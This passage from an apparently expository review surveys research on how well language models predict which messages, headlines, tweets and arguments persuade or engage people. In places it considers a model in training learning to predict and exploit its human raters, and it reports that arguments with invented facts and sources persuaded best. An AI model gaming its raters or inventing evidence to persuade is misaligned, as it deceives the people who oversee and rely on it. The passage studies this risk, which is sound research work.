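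They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict how well the messages would work. Among the practitioners, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better than chance. Laypeople overestimated how persuadable people were, and once the researchers allowed for that, the practitioners had no meaningful advantage. Long experience and self-described expertise on the issue did not help either.

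Sampling error may account for part of this. The study had fewer than 400 observations per message, so the measured effects must be noisy. But noise can't explain why experience made no difference, since the most experienced practitioners were judged against the same noisy measurements as everyone else.

Expertise helped in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, where academics and practitioners forecast the effects of the seven health messages more accurately than laypeople did, and the forecasts were correlated with the measured effects. Seven messages are very few, though, and Hewitt and colleagues, who studied a much larger archive of campaign advertisements, concluded that it is difficult to predict which ads will persuade. They add that the gains from testing ads go mainly to campaigns with enough money to run the winners widely.

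GPT-4 matched pools of people in the *Nature* paper, which is more impressive than matching a typical consultant because averaging forecasts can make them much more accurate. A practitioner whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.1 with the truth picks the better of two messages only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. But if a hundred such practitioners made independent errors, the average of their forecasts would have a correlation of 0.71 with the truth. Real practitioners share many errors because they have read the same books and worked on the same campaigns, so pooling their forecasts will help less, though the pool can still be a decent forecaster when hardly any of its members are.

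In the megastudies, however, the pooled experts were not very accurate either, and GPT-4, which matched them, ranked about 66% of survey pairs correctly. A campaign that would otherwise ask one consultant should probably prefer the model. The 66% isn't directly comparable with the results of Broockman and colleagues, because the messages were different. The comparison with experts is mostly irrelevant to the worry about raters, because a model in training doesn't compete with political consultants.

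### Anthropic's contrary result

An early attempt at something similar by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, failed. The company wanted to know whether its newer models wrote more persuasive arguments than its older ones. Its study, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), had 3,832 participants and covered 56 claims on 28 topics, such as whether the state should regulate emotional AI companions. The researchers chose topics on which few people had settled views. Each participant rated a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read an argument of about 250 words in its favour, and rated it again. An argument's score was the average change in rating among three readers.

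The arguments came from human writers and from Claude models under four prompts. They differed in persuasiveness, which gave forecasters something to predict. Logical reasoning and evidence worked better than emotional or rhetorical language, and the most persuasive arguments overall came from the prompt that allowed the model to invent facts and sources.

Anthropic then tried using models in place of the human readers, asking them to consider a claim, read an argument and report any change of view. The models' scores did not correlate well with the human results. The company suggests that models may favour arguments written by models, or may be too willing to agree with any argument. It also suggests that the models of the time may have lacked the social understanding to judge persuasiveness at all.

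The result is hard to weigh against the *Nature* study, because Anthropic reported it in a few lines and gave no correlation. The human scores were also very noisy. If readers' changes in rating have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the true averages of the arguments have a standard deviation of 0.3, then scores based on three readers have a reliability of only 0.21. Even a perfect forecaster would then have a correlation of just 0.46 with those scores. Both standard deviations are invented, but the true differences between arguments can't have been large, because most of Anthropic's participants either didn't change their rating or raised it by one point. A poor correlation is therefore weak evidence that the models couldn't forecast.

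The method may also matter. Anthropic's models reported their own change of mind, whereas GPT-4 in the *Nature* study answered as other people, with and without the message. A model that agrees with everything will report a large shift after every argument, so its reports will be of little use for predicting which argument moves people more. If the suspicion about agreeableness is right, asking the model what *other* people would think could avoid some of this problem.

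Other researchers have tried to predict the data Anthropic released. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) gave models the claim, the argument and a reader's first rating, and asked them to predict the reader's rating after reading the argument. They tested Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, and OpenAI's o3, and averaged their results. The typical error (the root mean squared error) was 1.55 points on the 7-point scale with a simple prompt and 1.44 with a better one.

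The researchers then had the models score each argument on six persuasion strategies, such as attacking a reputation or justifying a position, and trained a small neural network to turn the scores into a prediction. The error fell to 0.82, but this may not reflect a better understanding of persuasion. Most readers moved by one point or not at all, so predicting "no change" every time would be off by at most a point for most readers. The prompted models may have done no better than that, and a network trained on 2,757 examples could reduce the error a lot just by learning that most readers barely move. An error score for individual readers doesn't show whether the model can tell a good argument from a weak one.

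*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) used the same data for an easier question, whether a reader's opinion went up, went down or stayed the same. Its main finding on this data was that persuasion skill learned from Twitter posts transferred well to Anthropic's arguments. This is evidence about what training can add, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic's models were poor judges or its measurements were too noisy.

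Two years later, the problem that Anthropic ran into remains. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, report that automated methods agree strongly with people when scoring arguments, but that agreement is mixed when measuring changes in belief or behaviour. They also tested fifteen models with nine published methods, most of which use a model as the judge or as the person to be persuaded. The methods disagreed widely on which model was the best persuader. Seven models came first on at least one method, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight methods that gave consistent results, the average rank correlation was 0.25.

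Some of this disagreement comes from differences in the tasks and from how refusals are scored, rather than from bad simulation. The tasks range from arguing for an opinion to conning someone out of money, and some models refuse the more harmful ones, which counts as a failure to persuade. Leaving out refusals would therefore raise the agreement somewhat. But until the results of such methods match results from people more closely, a model's success in persuading another model is a poor substitute for a measured effect on humans.

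### Experiments beyond messages

Researchers have also tested models on experiments that aren't mainly about messages. Cui and colleagues simulated 156 published psychology experiments and found the high rates of hits and false alarms described earlier. *The AI interviewer* gives figures for GPT-4 alone, apparently from a version of the project with 154 experiments. GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which include audience-specific effects. This gap is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of whom a message will persuade.

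In the test on 276 field experiments in economics, GPT-4 chose among possible outcomes and was right about 78% of the time. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes its performance as highly uneven, with worse results for studies on gender and studies outside Western countries. That is consistent with a model trained mostly on Western text. Both projects gave credit for predicting the direction of an effect, which is easy when the direction is obvious, as it is for most leaflets.

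### What newer models add

The main figures on messages still come from GPT-4, a model from 2023. But Ashokkumar and colleagues found that correlations stayed high with prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. Open-weight models also make the work easier to check because, as Bickley notes, a company can change or withdraw its model without notice. The public demonstration on the researchers' website runs on the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, not the model that produced the 0.85 correlation.

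Newer models could be much better. In the test by Lippert and colleagues, GPT-4 did as well as the pooled experts, though GPT-3.5 had been useless. But no study like the one in *Nature* has tested the best models of 2026, and the closest recent work either uses small models or forecasts something other than messages.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used a megastudy of 11 climate interventions with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Li and Ji simulated each participant with the small, cheap models GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policy and a measure of environmental action, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The models missed the measured effects by about 9 points on average, compared with about 4 for two ordinary regressions. But the models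 reproduced individual people's answers almost as well as the regressions did.

Trying to make the simulated people more realistic could make the forecasts worse. Li and Ji looked for the prompt that best reproduced the control group's real answers, as a researcher would have to do before knowing any effects. The prompt that did best showed the model examples of similar respondents, but it worsened the forecasts of effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude's error on action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Another prompt had the model reason from a psychological theory of how values lead to action. It reduced the errors in eight of the nine combinations, but testing prompts against the control group would not have reliably identified it.

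The models' forecasts depended partly on what the messages said. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite way, GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for belief and policy support generally fell, as they should have, but its forecasts for action moved in no consistent direction. The model seems to have predicted people's behaviour partly from their attitudes, since belief and action had a correlation of 0.39 among simulated participants but only 0.11 among real ones. Across the interventions, the human effects on belief and on action were essentially unrelated (−0.03), so even perfect forecasts of changes in belief would not have identified the interventions that got people to act. In the review of 317 studies mentioned earlier, by contrast, the messages that did better on attitudes also tended to do better on behaviour.

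Li and Ji's main score concerns the size of effects, so it doesn't contradict the finding that GPT-4 ranks messages fairly well but exaggerates their effects. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* reports a more directly disappointing result from two vaccination trials, whose interventions ranged from informational nudges to cash. Models trained on pilot data learned to reproduce the vaccination rate in each group and, where the questionnaire recorded attitudes, to identify who was likely to get vaccinated, but they did not reproduce how the interventions changed behaviour. When the researchers used the models' predictions to make the estimates from human data more precise, the predictions helped no more than a regression with four questionnaire items.

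The best results from current models come from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of recent studies, nearly all randomized trials, and asked directly for the effects. All the studies' results came out after the model's cut-off date, and the models had no web access. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers released since May 2026. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers. By squared error, which gives large misses more weight, Astra's forecasts were 39% better than that guess, and 55% better after allowing for sampling error in the studies that reported it.

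The exaggeration had also nearly disappeared. For Astra and two recent Claude models, the line relating measured effects to forecasts had a slope between 0.86 and 0.90. The slope would be 0.5 if every forecast were twice the measured effect. Newer models may be better at predicting effect sizes, but the method also differed. Vivalt asked the models to forecast the effect directly and allow for uncertainty, instead of simulating people's responses and calculating the difference between groups.

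These experiments did not test messages, and the forecasts again cover many unrelated studies, so a good score partly reflects knowing which kinds of programme have large effects. Progress among the newest models was also modest. On the same 21 papers, the average squared error was 0.030 for GPT-5.1, between 0.022 and 0.024 for the next four models, and 0.021 for Astra. These results give little reason to assume that each new model ranks messages much better than the last.

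In Vivalt's study, each forecast came with a range meant to contain the reported effect 80% of the time. The ranges did so about 80% of the time, and were wider for effects that turned out to be harder to predict. If the same holds for messages, it matters for exploitation even if average accuracy stays the same, because a model could act only on the forecasts it has good reason to trust. Its average pair accuracy would then understate how useful the forecasts are, since a model choosing how to answer a rater can give an ordinary answer when it is unsure.

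## How well models predict clicks and changed minds, and what training on outcomes adds

Clicks, likes and arguments conceded in public record what people did without being asked, rather than what they told a researcher in a survey experiment. There are also far more of these records, so researchers can train models on them and see how much the forecasts improve.

### Headlines

Much of this work uses the Upworthy archive. The site's editors wrote several headlines for an article, and each visitor saw one of them at random, without the article. In one test, "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 views. A headline that cast Yoko Ono as the last obstacle to fracking in New York got 34 clicks from 2,734 views. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reports that the archive holds 32,487 tests, some of which compared images, with 538 million views in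 all. The average version got only about 54 clicks, so two equally good headlines will often differ by 10 clicks by chance.

Clicks show interest rather than agreement, so the archive can test only whether a model can predict how readers react to wording, which is one part of forecasting persuasion.

Ye and colleagues asked models to pick the catchiest headline in each test. GPT-3.5 did about as well as random guessing, which would have been right 33% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 38% to 40% of the time. Showing GPT-4 a few solved examples helped slightly, and about as much whether or not they named the true winner, so GPT-4 apparently learned the format of the task from them and little about what readers like. Models trained on the results of other tests reached 46% to 47%.

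Students did no better than chance, even on pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates. The survey asked which headline they found more attractive, though, so it measured their taste more than their ability to forecast. Ye and colleagues concluded that models could not replace testing, and used a trained model's forecasts as the starting point for live tests. In simulations on the archive, this method produced 8% to 9% more clicks than ordinary tests when there were few visitors to experiment on, and 4% to 5% more when there were many.

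In November 2026, Jung and An made a similar comparison with much stronger models. They compared only headlines that had run with the same article, image and opening paragraph. They trained on tests from before October 2014 and scored the forecasts on 2,892 pairs from later tests. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open base model from Alibaba with 8 billion weights.

| Forecaster | Pair accuracy |
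|---|---|
| 8B base model, prompted | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier using sentence embeddings, trained on clicks | 74.7% |
| 0.6B base model, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| 8B base model, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

Sentence embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. These are the most clearly separated pairs, so every figure would be lower on ordinary pairs. The gap between trained and untrained models is still very large. Without training, the 8B model is barely better than a coin flip, while a trained model with a thirteenth as many weights easily beats Opus, one of the strongest assistant models on the market.

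Better prompting narrowed the gap only a little. Opus reached 73.7% on a subset of 600 pairs with more reasoning and a majority vote over five answers, compared with 70.2% for single answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, rose from 62.8% to 71.2% when each question came with ten similar pairs and their winners. Sonnet gained more from examples than GPT-4 did in the earlier study, but it was still 15 points behind the trained 8B model.

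In training, the model sees the headlines from one test, labelled A, B, C and so on, and is asked which one readers clicked most. Training adjusts the model until the probability it gives each letter matches that headline's share of the click rates. If three headlines had click rates of 1%, 1% and 2%, the targets would be 25%, 25% and 50%. Jung and An froze the original model and trained only a small set of added weights.

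They also tried a method that scores each headline on its own and predicts its click rate as

click rate = σ(a + s)

where s is the model's score for the headline, a is the appeal of the article, and σ is a function that turns any number into a rate between 0 and 1. All headlines in a test share the same a, so a dull headline gets no credit for a popular story. This version reached 87.4%, but its lead of 0.9 points could be chance (the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 2.0). By the rule that Jung and An had registered in advance, it did not beat the first method.

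The gain required training on thousands of headline tests. The 8B model reached 77.8% accuracy when trained on a random quarter of the 7,537 sets of headlines, and 84.5% when trained on half. Even when trained on all of them, it picked the winner from all the headlines in a test only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Noise in the click counts must explain some of those misses, but an editor with enough visitors to run a test should still run one.

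Memorization probably doesn't explain the trained model's lead. Upworthy published only the winning headlines, so a model trained on the site's text might recognize winners. Jung and An gave the base model the first half of each of 600 headlines from the test period and had it write the rest. The model completed only one exactly, and it recalled winners no better than losers. This check would miss vaguer kinds of memory. Jung and An did not run it on the Claude models, but if those models had memorized winners, their scores would be inflated and the trained model's true lead would be even wider.

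The prompted models misread some cues, most clearly the question marks that the base model favours. Across the test pairs, having a question mark had a correlation of −0.17 with winning. Its correlation with being picked was −0.18 for the trained 8B model, −0.07 for Opus and +0.08 for the prompted base model. Opus therefore saw less than half of the disadvantage. In one pair, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click rate of 1.20%, and "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" had 0.27%. Both prompted models picked Batman. (It is an illustration, chosen from the pairs that both of them got wrong.)

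The base model still favoured headlines phrased as questions when asked which headline had the higher click rate instead of which one it would click. The new wording did make other models more accurate, by 2.5 points for Sonnet and about 10 points for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

The model learned more from training than a list of cues such as question headlines. A version of the 8B model trained without question headlines was just as accurate on pairs that contained them.

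A prompted model's consistency is a rough guide to which of its answers to trust. When Jung and An showed Sonnet each pair of headlines in both orders, it picked the same headline both times in 72% of pairs, and 75% of those picks were right. In the remaining pairs, its pick changed with the order, so it didn't help identify the right headline.

### Likes, news clicks and watch time

Likes on Twitter had shown the same pattern two years earlier, though not in a randomized test. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* paired similar tweets that the same company account had posted within 45 days of each other, one of which got far more likes. GPT-4o picked the more popular tweet 57% to 58% of the time, and 60% to 62% when given ten examples. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on likes reached 77% to 81%, scoring lowest on companies that were not in its training data.

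The same paper checked how well professionals predict which advertisements will work. Marketers at a large company had spent more than $10 million on over 1,000 advertisements, and the amount they spent on each had no significant correlation with how it performed. Spending is only an indirect measure of their predictions, but one would expect marketers to spend more on the advertisements they thought would do well.

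Jung and An also tried three other behaviours, comparing Sonnet with an 8B model trained on each one:

| Task | Chance | Sonnet, prompted | 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this short video in the top or bottom quarter for likes per view? | 50% | 58.0% | 78.0% |
| Which of the listed news stories did this reader click? | 22% | 38.6% | 38.1% |
| Which of two short videos did this viewer watch for longer? | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |

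Training helped a lot in predicting likes. The 78% comes from 200 new videos, for which both models had the title and a written description of four frames. When they had only the title, the trained model's advantage was smaller and less certain. On an earlier sample, a formula that used only length did almost as well as the trained model (68.6% against 71.8%).

For news clicks, both models were also given the last stories the reader had clicked. In a smaller sample, this history had raised both models' scores by about 9 points, and training on clicks added nothing measurable once Sonnet had it. Training on outcomes can't help much when the text contains little information about the outcome, and watch time was close to unpredictable from a video's caption, with or without training. The viewer's history raised Sonnet's score to 59.4% but didn't improve the trained model's.

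### Arguments that changed someone's mind

The Reddit community ChangeMyView provides a more direct measure of persuasion than clicks do. People post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. They award a delta (Δ) to a reply that changes their mind.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta. Eight models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, read one reply at a time, played the part of the poster, and said whether the reply had changed their view. The researchers measured agreement with the real posters by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

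κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Half of the replies had earned a delta, so chance agreement was 50%. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest kappa, 0.079, and GPT-5.5 the highest, 0.178, which means they classified 54% and 59% of the replies correctly. Judging replies one at a time is harder than choosing between two. If the model's estimates of persuasiveness are normally distributed for both good and bad replies, 59% accuracy on single replies corresponds to about 62% on pairs.

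The scores are low partly because the labels are noisy. Each delta is one person's decision, whereas a headline's click rate averages over thousands of readers. The poster may never have read the losing reply, or may have conceded to it after more discussion, which still counts as a failure in the data. Nobody knows how much this noise lowers the scores, so GPT-5.5's result doesn't show that it forecasts worse than GPT-4, which ranked about 66% of pairs correctly in survey megastudies.

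The models differed greatly in how often they accepted replies, but not in how well they distinguished successful replies from unsuccessful ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the unsuccessful ones, while GLM-4.7 accepted 38% and 27%.

Chen and colleagues then asked the same models to predict, as outside observers, whether the reply had changed the poster's mind. All eight predicted changed minds less often than before. Gemini did so for only 24% of the successful replies and 17% of the unsuccessful ones, so it went from overpredicting persuasion to underpredicting it without becoming more accurate. Chen and colleagues suspect that a model playing the poster tends to agree with whoever is addressing it, as assistant models often do. Asking about other people removes that pressure, and it also brought the models' use of most textual cues closer to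 that of the real posters.

The strongest cues had similar effects with models and posters. Longer replies and replies with links did better, and views in long or categorical posts were harder to change. Replies that used different words from the post did better with posters but worse with models. Confident wording helped only with posters. Replies that used "we" and "our" did worse with models, but those words made no difference to posters.

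Models also gave too much weight to credentials and personal experience, and too little to emotion. Purely emotional replies earned deltas 42% of the time from posters and 24% of the time from models, though there were only about 60 such replies. All of these are correlations, because nobody assigned the wording at random.

The models agreed with one another more than with people. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55, so even the pair that agreed least did so slightly more than any model did with the posters. This limits the gain from averaging several models, because they share many of their errors. If a campaign rewrites a message until AI judges accept it, the message may persuade those judges more than it persuades people.

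An older test used votes from debate.org, a defunct site where members recorded who had argued better and which side they agreed with before and after a debate. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 named the side that most voters thought had argued better in 60.5% of debates. Individual voters agreed with the other voters about as often (60.7%), and guessing among "pro", "con" and "tie" would be right a third of the time. However, voters could think a side had argued better without changing their minds.

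GPT-4 also predicted voters' opinions after a debate from their profiles and the text, and was right 44% of the time, compared with 40% for crowdworkers. But it had scored 43% on the same voters' opinions *before* the debate, without reading any arguments, so it may have been predicting which kinds of people hold which opinions rather than whom the debate would persuade. A conventional classifier trained on other voters reached 58% on the opinions before the debate, so training on real answers beat prompting here too.

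### Training on survey experiments

The next step is to train a model on experiments that measured attitudes. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, assembled SocSci210, a collection of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 survey experiments. They trained small open models on 170 of the experiments to predict each participant's answer, then tested the models on the other 40.

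The main score is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers in each condition, where 0 is a perfect match. Training reduced it from 0.205 to 0.151 for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, compared with 0.174 for prompted GPT-4o. Training also made the simulated answers about as varied as real ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of answers was 0.192 for people, 0.195 for a trained Llama model and 0.154 for GPT-4o. Predictions for individuals became slightly less accurate, which is to be expected, because realistically varied guesses are far off more often than guesses near the middle of the scale.

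None of these scores measures how well the models forecast persuasion, because Kolluri and colleagues did not score the differences between conditions. Suppose 43% of residents who read leaflet A support the driving charge, and a model trained on their answers predicts 43% for leaflet B as well. If the true figure is 42%, the prediction is nearly perfect, but it doesn't show which leaflet works better. The same problem affects the study's finding that the distance for unseen conditions fell by 71% when the models had trained on other conditions of the same experiments. Most of that gain could come from learning how people answer the question regardless of what they have read.

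### How much of the skill training adds

Language models can predict clicks with some skill without any training on clicks, and stronger models do it better. In the run that asked about each pair in both orders, with half credit when the answer changed, the assistant version of Qwen3-8B scored 56.5%, Haiku 61.4% and Sonnet 68.0%. Opus scored 72.1% in a separate run. The 8B base model scored 53.7%, close to the 8B assistant, so general assistant training doesn't seem to add much by itself, at least to a small model. The Claude models' higher scores probably come from size and general ability, but these models have also had far more assistant training than Qwen. None of these studies tested a frontier base model, so we don't yet know how well one predicts clicks before any feedback.

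The small base model's poor score also understates what it has learned from text. Jung and An left the 8B model unchanged and fitted a simple formula that predicts the winning headline from the model's internal activations. The formula reached 81.3%, while the model itself had scored 53.7% when asked. Some of that gain comes from fitting the formula to thousands of click results, since the classifier on ordinary sentence embeddings reached 74.7%. Even so, the base model seems to represent most of the features that separate good headlines from bad ones. It either hasn't learned which of those features attract clicks or doesn't use that knowledge when asked.

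A few thousand results can supply that knowledge for clicks, but results on attitudes are much harder to get. Upworthy ran more than 30,000 tests in about two years, while the largest persuasion experiments cover a few hundred messages, with noisier measurements. A model trained on clicks can't replace one trained on attitude change, because it learns only what interests people.

Developers have plenty of data about raters, because they collect large numbers of raters' judgements for feedback training. The model that imitates the raters is itself trained on these outcomes to predict their choices. If raters are like Upworthy's readers, a model that can't at first predict what will persuade them could still learn it quickly from their judgements.

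## How well models predict which audience a message will move

A forecaster can know that two groups hold different opinions without knowing whether a message will move them differently. In the invented city, 30% of drivers and 50% of non-drivers support the driving charge before receiving any leaflet. Suppose a forecaster knows both figures, and knows that leaflet A raises support by 3 points on average and leaflet B by 2, but assumes that each leaflet works equally well on everyone.

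| | Drivers, forecast | Drivers, actual | Non-drivers, forecast | Non-drivers, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, no leaflet | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Support after A | 33% | 31% | 53% | 55% |
| Support after B | 32% | 33% | 52% | 51% |
| Effect of A | +3 | +1 | +3 | +5 |
| Effect of B | +2 | +3 | +2 | +1 |

Every support forecast is within 2 points of the actual figure, and the correlation between forecast and actual support is 0.99. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the 20-point difference in opinion that existed before anyone saw a leaflet. The forecaster would still choose the wrong leaflet for drivers, sending them A when they respond better to B.

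Li and Ji found the same weak relationship in their climate data. Across 62 countries, the models' errors in predicting people's answers had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with their errors in predicting effects. Three of the ten countries where GPT-4o-mini predicted answers best were also among the ten where it predicted effects best, and two random lists of ten would share one or two. Country accounted for about 1% of the variation in errors on answers, but 12% to 16% for errors on effects. The models therefore predicted persuasion better in some countries than in others, but how well they predicted opinions in a country did little to indicate how well they predicted persuasion there.

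### Gender, ethnicity and party

In their 2024 preprint, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4's forecasts held up about equally well within each group of Americans they checked. But a forecaster who expects each message to work equally well on everyone could pass the same test.

The harder test is to forecast the gap, meaning how much more a message moves women than men, or Democrats than Republicans. GPT-4 did poorly on it:

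| Trait | Effects that differed significantly by trait | Raw correlation | Noise-corrected correlation | Rough raw score of a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 6.3% | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.3 |
| Ethnicity | 7.2% | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| Party | 15.4% | −0.03 | 0.41 | 0.7 |

The last column is a rough estimate and does not come from the preprint. At the usual threshold, about 5% of gaps would look significant by chance even if every message worked equally well on all groups. The 6.3% for gender is barely above that, so the measured gender gaps must be mostly noise. The 15.4% for party is what we would expect if about 47% of the variation in measured gaps were real, and the square root of 0.47 is about 0.7. The calculation assumes that true gaps are normally distributed and that every experiment measured them equally well, which is certainly not quite right.

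Estimates of gaps are noisier than estimates of average effects, so measuring gaps requires much larger experiments. Suppose 4,800 residents take part in a test of leaflet A, half of them drivers, and half of each group receive the leaflet. The typical chance error is then about 1.4 points for the average effect and 2.8 points for the gap between drivers and non-drivers, because each group has only half the people and both groups' errors affect the gap. Leaflet A's average effect of 3 points would just count as significant, but its 4-point gap would not.

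It would take four times as many people to measure the difference in a message's effect between two audiences as precisely as its average effect. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, detecting it as reliably takes sixteen times as many. Researchers rarely plan for this because they usually design experiments to measure the average.

Noise of this size can hide a useful skill. If true gaps have a standard deviation of 1 point and the chance error is 2.8 points, the reliability is about 0.11. A perfect forecaster's correlation with the measured gaps would then be 0.33, and a forecaster whose forecasts correlate at 0.5 with the true gaps would score about 0.17. With 50 messages, chance alone typically shifts a correlation by 0.14, so the test could hardly distinguish the second forecaster from someone guessing. Neither a low score nor a modest positive one is therefore enough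 to establish whether a forecaster has the skill.

Noise is enough to explain GPT-4's score for gender. It is a weaker explanation for party, where more of the gaps seem to be real and the raw correlation is still about zero. The corrected figure of 0.41 is hard to interpret. The standard correction divides the raw correlation by a positive number, which can't make −0.03 positive, so the researchers must have calculated 0.41 some other way. They may, for example, have given more weight to the larger experiments. If so, the raw figure could understate GPT-4's skill, because small, noisy experiments would obscure whatever the larger ones showed. But 0.41 is still weak evidence of skill, because the correlation is positive only after the correction.

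Even taken at face value, the corrected correlations imply that a model would correctly pick which of two messages has the larger gap between groups 55% of the time for gender, 63% for party and 69% for ethnicity.

*The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 did poorly on interactions in psychology experiments. This result is only loosely relevant here, because psychologists often study interactions between two features of an experiment, such as the wording of a task and its difficulty, rather than between a message and an audience.

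### Ninety-one matches, all of them null

Another way to score these forecasts is to count how often they match the experiment's conclusion. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for three foreign-policy experiments. The first tested whether people take more risks when a choice mentions lives lost instead of lives saved, the second whether the death toll affects how deliberate a military incident seems, and the third whether people judge a proposal differently depending on who made it.

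GPT-4o received profiles of real participants, each containing the person's survey answers and a short written portrait based on them, and responded as those people. It correctly predicted the average result in all three experiments, with an effect in the first two and none in the third. Without the profiles, it wrongly predicted an effect in the third as well.

The researchers then tested whether a personal trait changed a treatment's effect in 108 combinations of trait and treatment. The simulation matched the human data in 91 of them (84%), all cases where neither showed a significant difference. In six others, only the human data showed a significant difference, and in the remaining 11, only the simulation did. Predicting "no difference" every time would have matched the human data in 102 cases, 11 more than GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues don't treat the 84% as evidence that the model can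 predict who will respond.

In 108 tests, chance alone would produce five or six significant results, and the human data had six, so there may have been no real differences between groups for GPT-4o to predict. The researchers chose this kind of experiment partly because prominent examples had given stable results across countries, which suggests that different people react to them in much the same way. The simulation had 11 significant differences, about twice as many as chance would produce. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o generates false differences, because traits such as ideology and party overlap and the tests are not independent.

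An audience can also be a group that talks before it decides. Zhu and colleagues simulated groups of equals and leaders with advisers, using one GPT-4o agent per member. The treatments moved the simulated groups in the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons. But in two of the three experiments, simulated members disagreed with each other less after the discussion than human members did.

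### Digital twins of real people

A profile with someone's age, sex and party leaves out most of what could make that person persuadable. Researchers have tried to fix this with digital twins, which are simulations of particular people based on long questionnaires or interviews.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. In November 2026 they reported new simulations of the same people, made with Claude Opus 5.5 and tested on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Given only demographic details, Opus matched a person's answer 60.4% of the time, barely better than always giving the sample's most common answer (59.3%). Given the interview and the person's answers to other questions, it matched 72.8% of the time.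 People who took the survey again two weeks later repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time.

The participants had also taken part in five published experiments. Opus ranked the five average effects well, with a correlation of 0.92 when it had the full profiles. But when Park and colleagues compared the simulated and human differences between subgroups, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.28. Only two of the human differences were reliable, and Opus got the direction right for one of them. Most of the differences Opus predicted did not appear among the participants, though some may be real but too small to detect in a sample of about a thousand people. Even with a two-hour interview for every participant, Opus, a leading model, showed little sign of being able to predict which subgroups a treatment would move.

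Digital twins seem to do worse when the questions are new. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the people on 164 outcomes from 19 new studies. For each outcome, they calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. They also calculated accuracy, which is 1 minus the average gap between a twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale.

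| What the model knew about the person | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.080 | 0.734 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.145 | 0.746 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.197 | 0.748 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.001 | 0.629 |

The formula for pair accuracy implies that, using the 500 answers, the model can identify which of two people would give the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 55% using demographics. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't improve the predictions. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off.

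The two studies' results differ partly because their questions did. The General Social Survey asks about religion, family and politics, which people talk about in a two-hour interview. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked for reactions to unfamiliar things, such as whether someone would share a particular article, which is closer to reacting to a new message. In the study by Park and colleagues, the simulations also predicted choices in games played for real money poorly. None of the prompted versions did better than guessing the average choice for everyone.

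Moreover, all these individual scores measure people's answers, not a message's effect on them. Nobody can observe that effect directly for one person, because each person either reads the message or doesn't. Researchers can only check individual forecasts by grouping people, for example by comparing the measured effect among those the model predicted would be moved most with the effect among everyone else.

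### Predicting how smokers rate messages

Ratings avoid this difficulty, because one person can rate many messages. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30 who wanted to quit. Each had rated ten messages, drawn at random from a set of 124, on a five-point scale for the quality of the content and for how much the message would help with cravings and with quitting. The researchers gave several models a smoker's profile and ratings of seven messages, and had them predict the smoker's ratings of the other three.

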